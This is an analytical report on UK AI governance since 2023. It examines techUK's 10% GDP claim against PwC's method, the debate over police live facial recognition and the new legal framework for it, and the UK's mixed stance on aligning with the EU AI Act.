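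Ministers are less confident in this arrangement than they were in 2023. In September, a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

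On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the Commons Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before a British AI bill. He hopes to agree them as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. The compact would include independent checks on how developers manage risks. This is much closer to what Birtwistle wanted than anything in the White Paper. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but there is no timetable for a domestic bill.

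Some narrower powers exist or have been proposed. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had made none when Rough wrote in October. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry.

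Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read what appears to be the same amendment much more broadly, as giving wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that reading is right, the cyber security bill may give the UK some of the power over developers that Birtwistle asked for. Burnham has conceded that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. It was still before Parliament at the end of November.

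## Growth, facial recognition and the EU AI Act

Holden asked for light regulation partly because they expected AI to boost the economy. At the January 2023 hearing, they told MPs that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% by the end of 2030. MPs questioned that figure and challenged Holden's views on live facial recognition and the European Union's planned AI law.

### Ten per cent of GDP

Holden's examples in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) were mostly about ordinary business efficiency. During the pandemic, the online supermarket Ocado used an algorithm to find that dropping bottled water would free enough van space to serve 6,000 more customers a week. Banks were starting to use AI to spot fraud as it happened. Holden also saw room for growth because about 30% of finance and legal businesses used some form of AI, compared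 with about 12% in retail and hospitality.

Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, called the 10% figure "quite a remarkable claim". He said it meant an extra 1% of growth a year for eight years, in a country that had struggled to manage much more than 1.5% a year in total. With compounding, the extra growth is closer to 1.2 percentage points a year, so AI would have had to almost double the growth rate.

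Holden replied that the figure came from research done for the government, and that there was plenty of "low-hanging fruit" if ministers got regulation right. Bell then asked how much recent growth had come from AI, but Holden could not say. The chair, Greg Clark, asked for a letter answering both questions, and Holden agreed to write one.

The transcript gives no source for the 10%, but Holden's wording closely matches an earlier report by the AI Council, a group of government advisers. The AI Council (2021) wrote that AI "could deliver a 10% increase in UK GDP in 2030", citing a June 2017 report by the consultancy PwC. The business department also published PwC research on AI and jobs that repeated the figure, according to Computer Weekly's *AI estimated to provide 10% boost to UK GDP by 2030*. That may be the government research Holden meant.

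PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method behind its estimates. PwC's economists estimated how much AI would raise productivity, then scored products on how far AI could improve their quality, tailor them to customers or save people time. They fed the results into a simulation of the world economy and compared the simulated economy in 2030 with a baseline that left out any AI adopted from 2017 onwards.

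A 10% gain spread over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030 needs only about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. But if AI had added little by January 2023, nearly all of the gain would have to come in the remaining eight years, and Bell's objection would stand. The question Holden could not answer, about growth already achieved, was therefore the more important of the two.

PwC also tested what would happen if the world took ten years longer to adopt AI. The global gain in 2030 fell from $15.7 trillion to $11.2 trillion. A proportional cut would reduce the UK's 10% gain to about 7%.

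Holden's argument also doesn't match the £232 billion estimate it was meant to support. She said that for most techUK members the benefits came down to productivity, but Information Age's *Artificial intelligence could add '£232BN to UK GDP by 2030'* reports that PwC expected most of the UK gain to come from consumers buying more as products became better, cheaper and more personal. Ocado's vans are a good example of the productivity gains, which make up the smaller part of the estimate.

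techUK went on using the figure. techUK's *Growth Plan* (2024) projected a boost of "up to 10.3%" by 2030 and cited a government guide to a training fund. A notice for that fund, Cyber Exchange's *Flexible AI Upskilling Fund pilot*, gives the same percentage and PwC's £232 billion. By then six years remained, so a reader who took the gain as starting in 2024 would need about 1.6 extra points of growth a year. techUK also wrote that a new AI strategy could potentially raise GDP by 10.3%, which credits one government document with the effect of all the AI that PwC had modelled.

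The same plan cites a more modest estimate from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, that widespread use of AI could raise productivity by half a percentage point by 2028–29. techUK's wording doesn't make clear whether this is a total or a yearly gain. The £39.9 billion of extra revenue the plan links to it suggests a yearly gain, since half a per cent of UK GDP is only about £15 billion. Half a point a year would add about 4% over the eight years Bell asked about.

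Other recent estimates are at least as high as Holden's. In January 2025 a UK government press release quoted the International Monetary Fund as saying that AI, if "fully embraced", could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, productivity would rise 10% in under seven years. Skills England, a government skills body, has quoted a gain of up to £400 billion by 2030. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, research for Microsoft, put the gain at £550 billion by 2035, after using the AI model GPT-4 to judge which work tasks AI could support.

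So Holden's number was not unusual, but these are estimates of what could happen if adoption goes well, and Microsoft and PwC both sell AI products or advice. Official growth figures in 2031 will not be enough to check the estimates, because nobody can observe how the UK economy would have grown without AI. PwC warned that a recession or a trade dispute could hide the gains.

### Live facial recognition

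Live facial recognition software compares faces passing a camera with a watchlist and alerts an officer when it finds a close enough match. Police can use the same software to look for a missing child or a robbery suspect. The two uses differ in who is on the list and what happens to someone the software wrongly matches.

The MP Stephen Metcalfe raised the case of a child lost or abducted in a football crowd. Holden agreed that such uses were worth keeping and was wary of the "full ban" they saw in most of Europe. Holden also mentioned identifying mental illness. This example was confusing, because looking for signs of illness in a face is a different task from identifying a person, and Holden had just asked people not to lump different biometric technologies together.

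Holden also overstated Europe's opposition to facial recognition. Many members of the European Parliament did want a complete ban, but the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act allowed police to use the technology to search for missing children. The final Act has exceptions for finding missing people, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and locating suspects in serious crimes.

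For the UK, Holden proposed a small working group of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the ICO (the data protection regulator) and probably the Home Office. One of them could take the lead. The group would look for gaps in the rules and settle where police could use the technology. Holden expected the acceptable uses to be "very narrow and context-specific".

Dawn Butler, another MP on the committee, was "sceptical and scared" and thought Holden sounded excited about it. Butler cited Randall Reid, a 28-year-old Black man whom American police had jailed for almost a week over a robbery he was nowhere near, and asked whether regulation could remove bias and discrimination. Reid's case began with security footage, so rules covering only live facial recognition would not have applied to it.

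Holden said bias was "innately part of training data" and that developers could reduce it but not remove it entirely. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, had told the same hearing that all data reflects somebody's decision about what is worth measuring. He drew a firmer conclusion than Holden, calling the kind of police use Butler described a "no-go area" and saying it was better to give AI lower-level jobs such as processing case reports.

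Holden agreed that police could not use the technology in the way Butler described, and suggested that future regulation might deal with it. But if bias can only be reduced, someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. Software that wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000 would flag about ten innocent people in a crowd of 100,000, perhaps while police were looking for a single suspect. If it is less accurate on Black faces, Black people will probably be overrepresented among those ten. Police can require a closer match before an alert, but then they will miss more of the people they want to find.

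Facial recognition spread before Parliament settled any of this. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), ministers credited it with helping the Metropolitan Police make 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, for offences including rape. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objected that police and private companies had adopted the technology without any specific legislation.

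Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, another response to the consultation, describes the Metropolitan Police doubling their deployments and installing fixed cameras in Croydon. It also raises concerns about racial bias and children on watchlists. The concern about children complicates the missing-child example, because facial recognition can find a missing child only if police put the child on a watchlist. Rules therefore need to separate watchlists of people at risk from those of suspects.

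The government eventually concluded that the existing arrangements were not good enough. The Home Office's *Options assessment* describes oversight as a fragmented and hard-to-understand "patchwork" of bodies, including the ICO, the biometrics commissioner, the police inspectorate and the College of Policing. Holden's working group might have helped these bodies work together, but it would still have had no specific law behind it.

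On 4 November 2026, about six months later than planned, the government published its response to the consultation. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would apply in England and Wales to policing and some safeguarding work, and businesses would get their own code. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants more detail on the safeguards.

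These are still plans, and in the meantime police rely on more general law. Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reports that Shabana Mahmood cited court rulings, common law powers and data protection duties when a committee asked about the rules. In December 2025, techUK asked its members for views so that it could respond to the consultation.

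The uses under discussion have gone well beyond missing children. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that the Home Office was considering live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement. That use is hard to call narrow, because the cameras would scan large numbers of travellers and spectators. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights had already listed face scanning in public places without consent among its examples of AI uses that affect people's rights.

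### Criticising the EU AI Act while aligning with it

When Rebecca Long Bailey asked which countries the UK should avoid copying, Holden named the EU, though they said its approach was not necessarily bad. The EU AI Act, then a draft, would ban a few uses of AI and set strict duties for a list of high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications. Holden thought a "static list" would need constant updating. They also said the EU was regulating a definition of AI, while the UK was considering regulating outcomes.

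Both criticisms were overstated. The draft did define AI, but its strictest duties depended on what a system was for. It also let the European Commission add high-risk uses without a new law if they fell within one of eight areas, such as employment or policing. Holden's point was stronger for uses outside those areas, because adding one would require amending the Act.

Even so, Holden wanted UK rules to be compatible with the Act. The Act would apply to systems whose output was used in the EU, wherever the company was based, and many techUK members sold in the EU. Butler saw "a bit of a contradiction" in criticising the EU while asking for alignment. Holden replied that they were not "completely anti" the EU's approach, and that it would take time to see which side had chosen better.

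One can dislike the EU AI Act and still want UK rules to be compatible with it. For example, a company in Leeds that sells recruitment software in both Britain and France would have to document and test the product for its French customers, and would rather not repeat the work in a different format for a British regulator. If the UK accepted the same evidence, the company would benefit whether or not the EU's law was well designed.

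Butler's criticism is stronger against Holden's other ambition, for the UK to attract companies with a distinctive "pro-innovation" approach. If British rules are looser than the EU's, the Leeds company saves little because it still has to meet the EU's, and companies that sell only in Britain gain most. If British rules are just as strict, the UK has little distinctive to offer. Holden reasonably called it "a balancing act" but did not say how much freedom the UK should give up for easier trade.

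If regulators in several countries accepted the same AI tests and agreed on what counts as a pass, a company could test once and sell in all of them. Holden recommended that ministers watch AI Verify, a Singapore government toolkit, then at an early stage, that lets companies use technical tests and process checks to demonstrate responsible AI to the government. She also praised the UK's AI Standards Hub, which helps organisations understand international standards and contribute to new ones.

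By October 2023 Holden was making a new argument against the EU's approach, telling the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in *Large language models* (2023) that generative AI had caused "a lot of scrambling around" as the EU updated its draft AI Act. Holden said the UK's approach, by contrast, could "flex and move with the times".

The EU did have to rework its draft, which the Commission had written before ChatGPT, but the changes were useful. Ostmann told the same hearing that the revised draft would make developers give information to the companies using their models. Those companies could then check the models properly. The UK's plan did not ensure this, which was one of its main gaps. The UK had less to rewrite partly because it had not proposed any duties for developers.

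Holden also told peers that global standards were "fundamental", two weeks before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Repeating a comparison with climate change they had heard that morning, Holden said one country's efforts would achieve little if another was doing something harmful. This was a broader reason for alignment than the one Holden had given MPs, which was mostly about trade. It is also somewhat at odds with competing for companies through lighter rules, since other countries can do the same.

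The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposed delay supports Holden's worry that detailed AI law would be hard to keep up to date, although late standards are a different problem from a static list of uses.
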